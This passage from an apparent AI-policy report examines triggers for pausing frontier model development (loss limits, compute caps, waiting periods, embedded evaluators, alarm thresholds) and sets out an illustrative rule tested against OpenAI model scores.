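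| Waiting period | "Significantly greater capabilities" | An earlier model | A qualified agency | The model can't help improve later ones for 60–90 days |
| Cap on research computing | Share of chip-hours | The company's total computing | The company, checked by auditors | The company moves computing to other work |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Growth in capability or inputs | Open | Government evaluators | Penalties, or an order blocking release |

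### Progress that builds up behind a limit

Suppose developers agree not to train any model beyond a certain level for a year, but their researchers keep finding better methods. If those methods make training six times as efficient, the first run after the limit ends can use the whole gain at once. Capability then jumps instead of rising gradually, and safety researchers have less time to study the models in between.

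Larsen and colleagues raise this objection to a limit on loss. They add that rivals could steal the unused methods, and that a company that broke the agreement could quickly return to near the old trend. A similar catch-up may have happened by accident at OpenAI, if its loss fell so quickly in 2026 because it began using two years of unused pretraining research all at once.

Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI has this effect. A cap on research computing leaves chips that the company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that the company isn't yet using. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss, because the delay is worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. A regulator could also lift the limit in small steps, or restrict research on pretraining methods as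 well as the training runs.

The gradual approach seems the better safeguard, since it is hard to stop researchers from having ideas. But it works only if the limit ends as planned. If the limit ends because one company breaks it or a government drops the policy, the stored progress is released all at once.

### Work that moves elsewhere

A limit on one measure gives companies a reason to work on whatever that measure leaves out. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That model could then probably help build even more capable ones despite the limit.

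Larsen and colleagues answer that this makes a limit on loss incomplete but not harmful, since developers could add further limits later. This is convincing only if developers do add them. If lawmakers treated the first limit as the solution, it might delay better ones, although Larsen and colleagues think having any real standard is worth that risk.

A company could evade a limit on computing for capabilities research by describing work on a more capable model as safety research or product development. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that counting all of a company's work as capabilities research would prevent this, but would also leave it no computing for safety or for customers. Their narrower definition counts doubtful cases as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting some harmless work does less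 damage than missing work that speeds up AI. They exclude activities that use little computing, which keeps the audit manageable but could miss an important discovery made through one of those activities.

### Companies that choose their own baseline

A company that picks the tests, the reference period and the margin of error can delay an alarm without breaking any rule. Anthropic chose the 35-fold estimate in its threshold, OpenAI chose the pair of models in its example, and Google DeepMind chose the change to "historical rates". Outsiders may want a say in the next such choice even if all of these were made honestly.

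Embedded evaluators are the main remedy available. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had removed evidence from METR's report, and whether METR's findings depended much on that evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

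Outside auditors can verify a number, but that doesn't make up for a bad baseline. The reference model, the test results behind its score and the formula should therefore be public before the first measurement, so that outsiders can see when a company changes any of them.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Alarms lose their effect when they go off too often. OpenAI's old twofold trigger would now go off every two to four months, or every five to eight weeks if progress became twice as fast. Staff who have investigated ten alarms and found nothing may check the eleventh less carefully, and members of the public who have read ten warnings may not read the next one.

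Raising the threshold gives fewer alarms but lets more change accumulate between them. It is better to match the response to the size of the change. A small gain could trigger a day of automatic tests, while only a large total gain would trigger a full assessment and a delay. The public would hear only about the large gains, along with the running total. Regulators should also record what they find after each alarm, so they can raise thresholds that repeatedly give useless warnings. They should make these changes openly and between alarms, because moving a threshold when a company is close to it removes the protection it was meant to provide.

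### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration built from these parts. No company or government has proposed it, and other numbers could be reasonable.

1. Each company has a reference model, the last of its models to complete a full outside assessment. A public body publishes the model's name, its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and its loss per byte on a shared secret text.
2. Embedded evaluators measure both figures for every new frontier model, including models that the company uses only internally.
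3. A full assessment is due when a model scores at least seven points above the reference model, when its loss is at least 5% lower, or when 12 months have passed since the last assessment.
4. The company may not release that model, or use it to improve other models, until the evaluators have published their findings and 60 days have passed.
5. The assessed model then becomes the reference. Nothing else can change the reference.
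6. The public body also runs the CUSUM rate alarm described earlier, with a fixed expected rise of 1.2 points a month, an allowance of 0.3 and a threshold of 5. If the alarm goes off, the wait in clause 4 becomes 120 days for every company until the sum has stayed below 5 for six months.
7. If the index changes its method, the public body calculates the old and new versions side by side for a year, and an alarm on either one counts. Later revisions to the data do not cancel an alarm.
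8. Every published result includes the estimate, its margin of error and the distance to the threshold.

OpenAI's models provide a rough test of the seven-point trigger. The first reference is GPT-5, which scored 150, and the test includes only later models whose scores appear in earlier sections. GPT-5.2 Pro was 5.1 points higher in December 2025, which would not have triggered a full assessment. GPT-5.5 Pro was 11.7 points above GPT-5 in April 2026, so it would have triggered one and become the new reference. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, was 7.3 points above GPT-5.5 Pro and would have triggered another. A step rule with the same threshold would have missed GPT-5.5 Pro, because it was only 6.6 points above GPT-5.2 Pro.

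The result for GPT-6 Astra is too close to rely on, since its score comes from a later vintage of the index than GPT-5.5 Pro's. The loss trigger is also very sensitive to the pace of improvement. At OpenAI's rate before February 2026, it would go off about every two years, and at the rate since then, it would go off about every three months. If each trigger at the recent rate led to a 60-day wait, the company's newest model would be on hold for roughly two-thirds of the year.
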